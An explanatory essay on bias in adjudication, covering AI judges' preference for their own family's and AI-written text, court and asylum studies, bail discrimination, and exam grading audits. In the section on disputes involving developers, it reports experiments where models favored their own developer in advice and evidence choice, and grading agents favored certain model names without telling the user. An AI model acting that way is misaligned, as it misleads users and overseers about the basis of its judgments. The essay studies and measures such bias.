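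Models can also favor answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families and never let a model judge its own output. When each judge's support for its own family's answers was compared with its support for other families' answers, Qwen appeared biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers then got 62% support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the other three judges, while Yi's got 50% from the Yi judge and 42% from the other three. All four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

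Familiarity may explain the family effect. Text from a model's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused it.

### AI-written and human-written submissions

Models also tend to prefer AI-written text in general. In *AI–AI bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had five models choose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, and one did so 95% of the time. People chose them 36% of the time.

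Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed these results to see whether each model especially liked its own writing. The analysis fits

y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ × [i = j]

Here y(i, j) is how often model j chooses model i's text over the human one, and μ is the overall average. a(i) is how much the models in general favor model i's text, b(j) is model j's general tendency to choose AI text, and γ is the extra preference when a model judges its own text. The estimate of γ was about 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 5, so nearly all of the preference was common to the five models. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. None of the five models is newer than 2024.

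More recent work has had similar results. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models prefer AI-written summaries to human ones, even when another model wrote them. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model rated unlabeled AI stories above human ones, but human raters disagreed. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), a model that screens job applicants may favor résumés it generated.

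This preference may matter less when the rule depends on facts. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a model rated how relevant documents were to a search, and rewriting the documents with AI made no significant difference to its ratings. Judging whether a screen is cracked is more like judging relevance than literary merit, so Anna's chatbot might help her little with a refund claim but more with an essay.

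Revealing the author can reverse the preference. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) showed 556 people and 13 models literary passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes with false labels. Attributing a passage to a human raised its appeal by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the models. Anna's polished complaint might therefore help her unless someone mentions the chatbot, in which case it might hurt her.

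### Disputes that involve the developer

There is less evidence on whether models favor the companies that made them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

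Favoritism can also appear in the choice of evidence. In a test by Betley and colleagues, a user asked for research relevant to leaving an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. One well-known paper suggests that employees can make dull jobs more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

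Of the experiments by Betley and colleagues, the one on grading comes closest to adjudication. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all four answers to each question, and the researchers attached the names of four models at random. An unbiased grader would pick each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent picked "Claude 3 Opus" 37% of the time and "GPT-4o" 26%. A GPT-5.4 agent favored "GPT-4o" over "Claude 3 Opus" on everyday questions but not on proofs. Neither agent told the user that the names had affected its grades. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models.

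Models also favor their own providers' services when they write code, by up to 39.2 percentage points according to *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026). But none of these experiments had a model decide a dispute in which its developer was a party, so there is little evidence on that question. A tester could file the same billing complaint against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have a model from each company decide all three, and estimate γ with Žatuchin's equation, which allows for the possibility that every model finds complaints against one company more convincing.

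### Whether another model can take over

Withdrawal solves the problem only if someone without the tie can decide the case. In a billing dispute with Anthropic, a model from another company meets that condition, although its maker probably competes with Anthropic. If all models share a preference, no other model qualifies. Human courts have a *rule of necessity*, which lets judges with an interest hear a case when every possible substitute has the same interest. US federal judges have ruled on their own pay for this reason. The shop has a better option, which is to have a person decide the claim, because people didn't share the models' taste for AI writing.

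A substitute may have no tie to the case and still repeat the original model's mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers 400 times. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two models each have an error rate e, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

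P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e(1 − e)

If each model is wrong in 8% of cases (e = 0.08) and the correlation between their errors is 0.56 (ρ = 0.56), both are wrong in 4.8% of cases. A second model would therefore repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

Choosing a model from a different developer didn't make errors more independent in this experiment. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that errors overlap more among models from the same developer, but also among accurate models generally. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models improve. Using a different type of program may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs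 as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors between language models and decision models.

Small open-weight models make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between these errors and those of leading models, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. At those rates, a small model would still repeat roughly 45% of a leading model's mistakes, mostly by coincidence, and would make many others.

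Another company's model is therefore a reasonable substitute when the worry is bias toward a developer or an earlier answer, but a poor one when Tariq complains that the first model misread the rule.

### Hiding who wrote what

Redacting labels is easier than replacing the model, and it removes the labels' effect entirely. Instructions to ignore labels are less reliable. In the grading experiment, Betley and colleagues told the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment, which removed the bias from the Claude agent but not from the GPT agent. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it from both.

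Style is harder to hide. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced just two words in an answer with synonyms. Models then recognized their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Rewriting every submission in one style would hide more of the style, but it might also remove the detail in Tariq's description of the crack that entitles him to a refund.

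Hiding a developer's identity from its own model may be impossible. An operator can replace "Anthropic" with "the company" throughout a billing complaint, but the file will still describe the product, its prices and its terms of service. Claude could probably tell that they were Anthropic's, so the dispute should go to another company's model or to a person.

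## What court records show, and what an AI system's decision logs can show

The judges in the experiments knew that nobody would go to prison because of their answers. Court records contain decisions with real consequences, but researchers can't change one fact in an old case and see what the judge would have done. They can only study the cases the court happened to receive.

### Why a raw difference proves little

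In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, judges incarcerated 51% of African American defendants and 38% of white defendants in felony cases begun between 1995 and 2001. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012) report these figures in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* but don't treat the 13-point gap as proof of bias, because the two groups may have had different criminal records, charges or lawyers. Leaving such factors out of the comparison can make their effects look like an effect of race, a problem called *omitted-variable bias*.

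Researchers often respond by comparing only defendants with similar charges and records, as Baldus did for McCleskey v. Kemp. But they can adjust only for what the court wrote down, and although adjusting can reveal discrimination, it can also hide it. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) calls this second effect *included-variable bias*. In the refund shop example, the careless courier's breakages left Tariq with three past claims. An auditor who compared only buyers with the same number of past claims would find no difference between districts, because Tariq's district disadvantages him through those claims.

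### Random assignment in asylum cases

Many courts assign cases to judges at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge gets about the same mix, including features that nobody recorded. If one judge grants far more claims than a colleague at the same court, the difference probably comes from the judges, not the cases. This comparison is less exact than having many judges sentence from identical files, but it uses real decisions.

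*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, applied this reasoning to asylum in the United States, where a clerk randomly assigns each case to a judge. Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando* reports that immigration judges granted 54% of claims in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta between January 2000 and August 2004. Random assignment doesn't make those rates comparable, because the two cities receive different refugees. Comparisons within one court are much stronger evidence. *Refugee Roulette* found that Colombians in Miami had an 88% chance of asylum before one judge and a 5% chance before another.

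*Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) reports that female immigration judges granted asylum 54% of the time and male judges 37%. Among judges who had worked for a nongovernmental organization, the rates were 64% and 43%. These gaps are harder to interpret because judges' genders and careers are not randomly assigned, even though a clerk assigns their cases at random. Women may, for instance, have sat more often in cities with higher grant rates.

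### Race in Cook County

Abrams and colleagues measured each judge's racial gap, the difference between the shares of African American and white defendants the judge incarcerated. They used this gap because a judge's overall leniency doesn't show whether the judge treats parties differently. If cases are randomly assigned and race affects every judge's decisions equally, the gap should vary between judges only by chance.

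One of the three researchers spent several days at the courthouse watching clerks type case numbers into a computer, which picked a judge at random. The researchers also checked that defendants' race and sex varied between judges no more than chance would predict. The final data covered 34,227 cases and 70 judges.

To find out how much racial gaps would vary from judge to judge by chance, Abrams and colleagues replaced each case's outcome with that of a random case from the same month with a defendant of the same race. They repeated this 1,000 times. This procedure ensures that race has the same effect for every judge in the simulated data. The real gaps in incarceration varied significantly more than the simulated ones. The gap was 18 percentage points larger for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. The gap in sentence length was 10 months larger, but that difference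 could have been due to chance.

The true differences between judges are probably smaller than 18 points. The average judge had 489 cases, but only about 68 involved white defendants, so chance alone would put a typical judge's measured gap off by about six points. Abrams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether some judges were harsh on African Americans or others were harsh on white defendants. And if every judge had the same bias, the gaps would be equal and the test would not detect it.

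### Judges and parties from the same group

Other researchers ask whether judges favor people from their own group. Suppose a small claims court randomly assigns cases to Jewish and Arab judges, and plaintiffs win at these invented rates:

| | Jewish judge | Arab judge |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish plaintiff | 60% | 54% |
| Arab plaintiff | 45% | 51% |

Each group does six points better before a judge from the same group. Arab plaintiffs' weaker overall results don't affect this estimate, whether they come from weaker claims or from a prejudice that all the judges share. So the design can't detect a shared prejudice, though it can measure judges' favoritism toward their own group.

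In 2011, Shayo and Zussman used this approach to study Israeli small claims courts and found robust evidence that Jewish and Arab judges each favored their own group. In *Conflict and the Persistence of Ethnic Bias* (2017), they compared the conflict of 2000–2004 with the calmer years 2007–2010. They found no general decline in the bias, although violence had fallen, and the bias remained stronger in places that had seen more violence.

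In the largest study of this kind, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023), sharing the judge's gender or religion made no measurable difference to whether defendants were acquitted. The researchers collected more than 5 million Indian criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. The records didn't give anyone's gender or religion, so a program inferred them from names with over 97% accuracy. The researchers then compared similar defendants who faced the same charge in the same court and month but had judges of different identities. The data ruled out an effect larger than 0.6 percentage points, whereas earlier studies with similar designs had usually found effects of 5 to 20 points.

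In the final version, Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025) report that judges favored defendants only when the two shared a rare last name, a rough sign of caste, and this affects few people. India may differ from Israel and the United States, where ethnicity or race is especially prominent in court. But Ash and colleagues also found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished. The only earlier null result they found came from the largest earlier sample, 250,000 cases in Texas. This fits the idea that smaller studies with null results went unpublished, since a small study can reach statistical significance only by finding a large effect.

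### Equal risk in New York

Even when cases are randomly assigned, two judges can have different racial gaps in their release rates without either treating equally risky defendants differently by race. Suppose 30% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. One judge is good at identifying these defendants. Regardless of race, she releases 50% of them and 90% of everyone else, so she releases 78% of white defendants and 74% of Black defendants. Another judge can't tell who they are and releases 76% of each racial group. Their gaps are four points and zero. Some of the variation in Cook County could have arisen this way, from judges giving different weight to facts that correlate with race.

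Arnold and colleagues addressed this in New York City by comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Their measure for each judge is

Δ = Δ₀ × (1 − μ) + Δ₁ × μ

Δ₀ is the white release rate minus the Black release rate among defendants who would behave, Δ₁ is the same difference among those who wouldn't, and μ is the share of all defendants who wouldn't.

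Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge who released everyone would reveal the true misconduct rate for each race, and because cases are randomly assigned, that rate would hold for every judge's defendants. No judge does this, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the most lenient ones. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of a group see misconduct from 20%, 24% and 28% of those released, extending the straight line gives an estimate of 32% for the whole group.

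The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges. White defendants were released 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and a gap of 4.2 points remained between defendants with equal misconduct potential. By the same measure, 87% of judges discriminated against Black defendants. Adjusting for criminal history and type of crime would have hidden 0.7 of the 4.2 points. These estimates depend on the extrapolation being right.

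This kind of discrimination is broader than an irrelevant-party effect because it includes the indirect harm done when a judge or program ignores race but relies on a criminal record that exaggerates Black defendants' risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), by the same three economists, tested a machine-learning algorithm that had never received defendants' race. The algorithm recommended releasing white defendants 8 points more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. A party swap would have found no effect, as with any redacted file. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the random assignment of human judges to remove this disparity from algorithms, and the predictions became more accurate.

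### The hungry judges

The best-known study of court records, published by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso in 2011, found that Israeli parole boards' rulings varied with the order of cases. The boards heard cases in sessions separated by food breaks. According to *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016), the share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost 0% at the end, then returned to 65% after the break. Many readers concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

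That conclusion holds only if the cases at the end of a session are like those at the start. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that they were different. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole regardless of the hour.

Glöckner showed by simulation that even a rational judge could produce a similar pattern, because favorable rulings take longer. Suppose a refusal takes five minutes, a grant takes ten, and lunch is in seven minutes. A judge who glances at the next file and expects to grant parole will leave it until after lunch, but will deal with a likely refusal straight away. The last ruling before lunch is then nearly always a refusal, even though hunger hasn't affected any of the rulings.

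Mind Hacks' *rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016) points out that this doesn't prove hunger has no effect. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that the drop is too large to have a psychological cause. The dispute matters for AI because advocates of automated decisions cite the study. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) objects that such a doubtful result shouldn't be a reason to use AI in law.

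### Applying one judge's rules to another's cases

Researchers can't rerun a court's old cases with a different judge, but they can fit a simple model to each judge and run that instead. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with 22,361 bail rulings by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each ruling, the magistrate either granted or refused a personal bond, which releases the defendant without an upfront payment.

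The models were *decision trees*, short sequences of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants. Manchanda and colleagues first removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree could predict. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of the remaining rulings. If a tree matches 85% of those and none of the removed cases, it matches only about 70% of all rulings, whereas refusing every bond would match 82.5%. Still, some trees learned more than to refuse every bond, since they were about equally accurate on grants and refusals.

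Trees fitted to one magistrate's rulings did much worse on other magistrates' cases. Those fitted to Judge 16 were wrong about 6% of the time on that judge's rulings, but far more often on the cases of Judges 1 and 8. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave different answers 94% of the time.

Manchanda and colleagues also paired up similar cases. Pairs decided by the same magistrate had the same result 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for pairs decided by different magistrates. Two rulings drawn at random from the whole dataset would match 71% of the time, because most are refusals, so their description of 55% as close to random guessing is doubtful. The difference between 76% and 55% is more informative, though it may partly reflect differences between the cases each magistrate received. A program could identify the magistrate from the case file alone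 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance, so cases weren't assigned perfectly at random.

The removed cases may be the most useful part of the study for anyone designing a log. Manchanda and colleagues read 100 of them and found an explanation for every one. Someone had ticked the wrong box, or the magistrate knew about charges in another county or had heard details that the database didn't record. Two assaults could look identical in the data although one was far more violent. A researcher without the hearing notes might have called those magistrates arbitrary.

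### Replaying an AI system's log

An operator can avoid this problem by storing everything its model receives. A tester can then run a party swap on any logged case without random assignment, because the same model decides both versions. Replay could also settle a dispute like the one over meal breaks. If a shop's model approves fewer refunds in the afternoon, the shop can rerun those files at nine in the morning, in random order, to check whether the cases themselves explain the drop.

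The tester should start by replaying cases unchanged. If two replays differ from each other on 2% of cases but differ from the logged decisions on 8%, then probably either the log is missing something or the supplier has changed the model since.

A random sample from the log also shows how much a party effect matters in practice, because it contains easy and close cases in their real proportions. If 1,000 buyers a month have names like Tariq's, and the system grants them refunds 3 percentage points less often than it would under Anna's name, those buyers get about 30 fewer refunds a month because of their names.

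### Cases that never reach the system

Replay can't test a claim that nobody filed. Suppose 1,000 buyers in Anna's district and 1,000 in Tariq's receive broken laptops. The claim form is hard to follow for people who speak Tariq's dialect, so 900 buyers file in Anna's district and only 600 in his. If the adjudicator refunds 90% of claims from each district, it pays 810 buyers in Anna's and 540 in Tariq's, and still passes every party swap. The shop would notice the missing claims only by comparing its log with delivery records or a survey of buyers.

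Cases can also leave the system before the model's decision becomes final. Texas sends human scorers the essays its scoring engine is least sure about, so a log of final machine scores would overrepresent essays that are easy to score.

The shop, like New York, is missing some outcomes. If it inspects a laptop only after agreeing to a refund, it can discover undeserved refunds but not undeserved refusals. To fix this, it could refund a random 2% of claims whatever the model recommends, and inspect those laptops to estimate how often the model wrongly refuses buyers in each district. These refunds would serve the purpose of the lenient judge that New York lacked. Some buyers would get refunds while others with the same claim were refused, but the shop would have to accept this small inconsistency to find larger ones.

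### Changes after an update

Suppose the shop refunded 70% of claims in January and 64% in February, after a model update. The raw drop doesn't show that the new version is stricter, because February's claims may have been weaker. To separate the causes, the shop can run February's claims through the old version:

total change = (new version on February's claims − old version on February's claims) + (old version on February's claims − old version on January's claims)

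If the old version refunds 65% of February's claims, the update accounts for one point of the drop and the change in claims accounts for the other five. Even a one-point change needs checking by group, because the refund rate could have stayed the same for 90% of buyers and fallen ten points for the 10% with names like Tariq's.

The shop has to run this comparison before its supplier retires the old version. If the shop can use both versions for a while, it can instead assign new claims to them at random, as courts assign cases to judges. It can catch unannounced changes by running the same few hundred files every week and adding recent ones as the caseload changes.

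### When people override the model

Party effects can return when judges act on a model's output. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when setting bail, and the recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without money bail. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges were more likely to override this recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with more white residents also changed their practice more. Defendants with the same score could therefore get different results, which a test of the score alone would not have shown.

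The refund shop could have the same problem. Suppose its model refuses 100 late claims from buyers like Anna and 100 from buyers like Tariq, and the staff who review refusals reverse 30 of the first group and 15 of the second. Buyers like Anna then get twice as many refunds, even though the model treated both groups alike. The shop can discover this only if its log records the model's recommendation, the reviewer and the final decision separately.

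The difference between 30 and 15 is a raw gap, like the one in Cook County. It may exist because more of Anna's group phoned to explain that they had been in the hospital. The shop can't rerun its reviewers, but it can hide buyers' names from them on a random half of the refusals. If the gap closes on that half and remains on the other, the names caused it.

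## Evidence from grading

Schools have long hidden students' names from examiners, so grading provides evidence on how marks change when graders know whose work they are reading. Researchers can also give copies of one exam to dozens of teachers, which courts cannot do with a trial.

### Caste labels on exam scripts

In April 2007, 69 children in an Indian city took an exam in math, Hindi and art for a prize worth more than half their parents' monthly income. For *Discrimination in Grading*, Hanna and Linden (2012) photocopied the exams and gave each copy a cover sheet with a randomly assigned name, age, gender and caste. 120 local teachers each graded 25 copies, knowing their marks would decide who won.

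Copies with a lower-caste label scored 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations below copies with the highest-caste label. The gap is at most 1.5 percentage points, too little to change the rank of a child in the middle of the group. The upper figure may be too high, because the scripts that got lower-caste labels happened to be slightly weaker. When Hanna and Linden adjusted for a blind grade from their own staff, the estimate fell to 0.03 standard deviations.

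The penalty came from lower-caste teachers, and it was larger for scripts they graded early. Hanna and Linden infer that teachers used caste as a clue to the right mark while they were still unsure of the standard, since simple dislike would have affected late scripts just as much. A model that grades every script afresh, without sample answers, is always in the position of a teacher grading the first script. A tester should therefore check whether adding graded examples shrinks the effect of a label.

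Teachers' marks for the same script varied widely, and these differences were much larger than the caste penalty. The teachers had an answer key for math and Hindi but could award partial credit as they liked.

### Named and blind marks in Israel

*Blind marking* means grading work without knowing who wrote it. Israeli high-school students take two exams in each subject for their final certificate, one to three weeks apart, with the same format and questions from the same bank. Their own teacher grades the first. Two outside examiners, who see only an ID number, grade the second. Lavy (2008), in *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?*, used the two marks to calculate

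γ = (boys' named mark − boys' blind mark) − (girls' named mark − girls' blind mark)

Boys did worse relative to girls in their teachers' marks than on the blind exams in all nine subjects. The difference, γ, ranged from −0.053 standard deviations in literature to −0.180 in English. In English, boys scored 0.114 standard deviations above girls on the blind exam but 0.066 below them in their teachers' marks. If the only difference were that girls knew more, or if teachers were equally generous to everyone, γ would be zero.

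Penalties for bad behavior seem to explain little of the gender gap. When Lavy adjusted for students' eleventh-grade marks from teachers, which should reflect similar behavior, the twelfth-grade math gap fell only from 0.118 to 0.104. The gap also varied with the teacher's age, gender and experience, which suggests that teachers caused it.

The outside examiners could sometimes guess a student's gender from handwriting or from Hebrew verbs, which have masculine and feminine forms, so the grading wasn't completely blind. But the gap was similar in subjects where students mostly wrote numbers or ticked boxes.

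### What a test is meant to measure

Testing specialists have their own version of the requirement to treat like cases alike. They call the ability that a test is meant to measure its *construct*. A test has *measurement invariance* if people with equal ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research relevant to medical students, describes a violation of the requirement to treat like cases alike. Programs that detect AI-written text wrongly flagged more than half of essays by non-native English speakers, whose simpler vocabulary and sentences resemble AI writing.

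What an exam is meant to measure, its construct, determines which facts are merits, as the refund rule did for the shop. Suppose Anna and Tariq both take an English exam and a history exam. Tariq, who isn't a native speaker, makes the same points as Anna but writes sentences like "Bread was becoming more expensive since two years." The English exam has ten marks for ideas and ten for language, while the history exam has twenty for explaining causes and none for language.

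| | Anna | Tariq, graded correctly | Tariq, graded by a faulty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: ideas | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| English: language | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| History: causes | 16 | 16 | 13 |

Tariq should lose four marks in English for his phrasing, but the faulty system deducts six because the phrasing also lowers its mark for his ideas. In history he should lose no marks for phrasing, but the system deducts three. An auditor who expected no gap between Tariq's and Anna's marks in English would call a correct grader biased, and one who excused any gap there would miss the two marks wrongly deducted for ideas. The auditor should rewrite Tariq's scripts in Anna's phrasing and compare the marks on each criterion. The rewriting must keep his meaning, including his mistakes. If a grammatical mistake leads Tariq to write that riots caused the food shortage when he meant the reverse, a history grader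 can fairly deduct marks.

### Auditing against human scores

Nobody can observe ability directly, so the standard audit uses human scores instead. The auditor takes essays that got the same human score and checks whether the machine gives one group higher marks than another. A simpler version compares averages for each group, using the *standardized mean difference*:

(average machine score − average human score) / standard deviation of the scores

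Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, report such an audit for the testing organization ETS. They trained a small language model on 10,875 school essays. The difference was 0.146 for white students and between 0.148 and 0.178 for the other groups. The model also agreed with human raters slightly more often on white students' essays, which Badola and colleagues attribute to the large share of white students in the training data. But group size can't explain much, because the results were almost the same for Hispanic students, who wrote 28% of the training essays, and Asian students, who wrote 4%.

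*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) matched essays more closely. An open-weight model scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, on a five-point scale. The public data give human ratings only as low, medium or high bands. Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. It placed 52% of the European group's low-band essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

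These gaps may be partly real differences in quality. As Gayed notes, the bands are wide, so European writers may cluster near the top of each one. Noise in the human scores has a similar effect. If H is an essay's human score, M is the average for the writer's group, and r is the share of variation in human scores that reflects real differences, then the best estimate of the essay's true quality is

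M + r × (H − M)

If r is 0.8 and two groups average 3.6 and 3.1, the estimates for essays with a human score of 3 are 3.12 and 3.02. A perfect grader would therefore appear to favor the first group by 0.1 points. I made a rough calculation for TOEFL by fitting a bell curve to each group's share of essays in the three bands. With r at 0.8, a perfect grader would show a gap of about 0.17 points in the medium band, roughly half the gap Gayed found.

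Biased human scores are a more serious problem for the audit. Suppose human raters score Tariq's group 0.3 points too low. A system that copies their bias would pass because its scores show no gap from theirs, but a system that grades the group correctly would fail because it would seem to favor the group by 0.3 points. If a developer trained a grader on marks from Lavy's teachers and audited it against the same marks, the audit would not detect the penalty for boys.

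### High correlation with a professor

Large language models now supplement older scoring software in large-scale testing, according to the Center for Assessment (2026). They also agree closely with some human graders. Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Machines*, had models grade exams in four subjects from top-30 US law schools. When the models had a detailed rubric, their marks correlated with the human grader's at up to 0.93, where 1 means that the two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly. Eric Posner, one of the co-authors, had earlier found a very high correlation on his own Contracts exam after giving ChatGPT little guidance, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*

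A correlation of 0.93 is compatible with a large irrelevant-party effect. Suppose a professor's marks have a standard deviation of 10 points and a model's marks correlate with them at 0.93. Now suppose the model also takes five points off one in ten students because of a foreign-sounding name. If those students are otherwise typical of the class, the correlation falls only to 0.92, but a student in the middle of the class drops to about the 31st percentile. Taking five points off everybody would leave the correlation unchanged. If the professor also marks down students with foreign-sounding names, a model that does the same will correlate better with the professor's marks than one that doesn't.

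Johnson and Zhang (2024), two researchers at ETS, stress that accuracy is only one part of responsible use. The Hechinger Report describes their test of GPT-4o on 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. GPT-4o wasn't told the students' race. On a six-point scale, it scored Asian American students 1.1 points lower than human raters did. The difference was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students.

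The same pattern could arise because GPT-4o gives few high marks. Human raters gave 732 essays a perfect 6, while GPT-4o gave only three, and Asian American students had written the strongest essays on average. Human raters gave an average of 3.7 to all students and 4.3 to Asian Americans, while GPT-4o gave 2.8 to all students and 3.2 to Asian Americans. A grader that ignored ethnicity but added only two-thirds of a point for each extra point from the human raters would produce those averages. An older ETS program made the opposite error on the TOEFL, scoring essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong too high, so a school can't predict the direction of a gap from an earlier system.

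### The same answer with a different name or style

A party swap compares two machine scores for the same work, so it avoids the problems with human scores. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes a party swap by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 graded identical writing samples with different descriptions of the student. The scores shifted with the student's race, social class and type of school.

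Status also affects AI reviews of research papers. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that AI reviewers rated papers higher when their authors were senior or worked at prestigious institutions, and the difference changed whether some papers were accepted. Some of this preference appeared only in a finer-grained score, while the final ratings looked neutral.

Blind marking removes a label, but it leaves the student's style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions and reworded each in three ways, intending to keep the content the same. They told two models to ignore grammar, style and informal language. Essays still lost these marks out of ten:

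| Rewording | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In math and programming, the only statistically significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted from math answers with non-native phrasing. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective. But turning an argument into slang may also make it less precise, and the study included no neutral rewording to measure how many marks an essay would lose from any rewrite. Both models are also old, and each figure in the table is based on only 20 essays.

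A model might also infer who the student is and grade accordingly. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o whether the writers of school essays were native English speakers. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 75 to 87% of the time. But native speakers wrote over 90% of the essays on five of the six topics, so always guessing "native speaker" would also have been accurate on those topics. On some topics, GPT-4o's scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them correctly. But the essays it identified probably had the most non-native phrasing, which may have caused both the identification and the larger errors.

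Evidence on dialect comes mostly from outside grading. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, often preferred mainstream English to equivalent texts in African American Language, and matched human preferences 4% less accurately on the African American Language texts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models rated tweets in African American English worse on personal traits, and that the bias grew when models compared two dialects directly. Schools that have a model compare essays in pairs should therefore test that format separately for dialect bias.

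A tester also shouldn't rely on only one kind of demographic cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that names, dialect, chat history and explicit labels can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### England's 2020 exam algorithm

In 2020 England applied one formula to students across the country, and it made their grades depend on their school's past results. The government had canceled exams because of the pandemic. Teachers instead predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, expected the predictions to be generous, so in all but small classes its algorithm used only the ranking. For every grade, it calculated the share of students at a school who should get it:

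share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years, q is the share predicted from the earlier exam results of this year's students, and p is the same prediction for the school's previous students. The last term, r, is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were available. The algorithm then assigned the grades in order of rank.

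Suppose nobody at a school got the top grade, A*, in chemistry in those years, and this year's students have the same earlier results as their predecessors. Then C is 0 and q equals p, so the best chemist at the school can't get an A*, however much she knows. At a school where 20% of students usually got an A*, the top five in a class of 25 would get one.

The algorithm had no noise, since the same data always produced the same grades. Changing only a student's school in the data, while keeping the same rank and earlier results, would have immediately shown the school's influence on the grade. Ofqual compared gaps between groups of students with those of earlier years and reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias. This was a weak test because the algorithm was designed to reproduce past results.

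A school's record can reasonably predict its overall results, and Ofqual could defend using it as evidence of how the students would have done, much as the refund shop might defend using Tariq's past claims. But a grade is supposed to certify what one student knows, and an exceptional student at a weak school had no way to show it.

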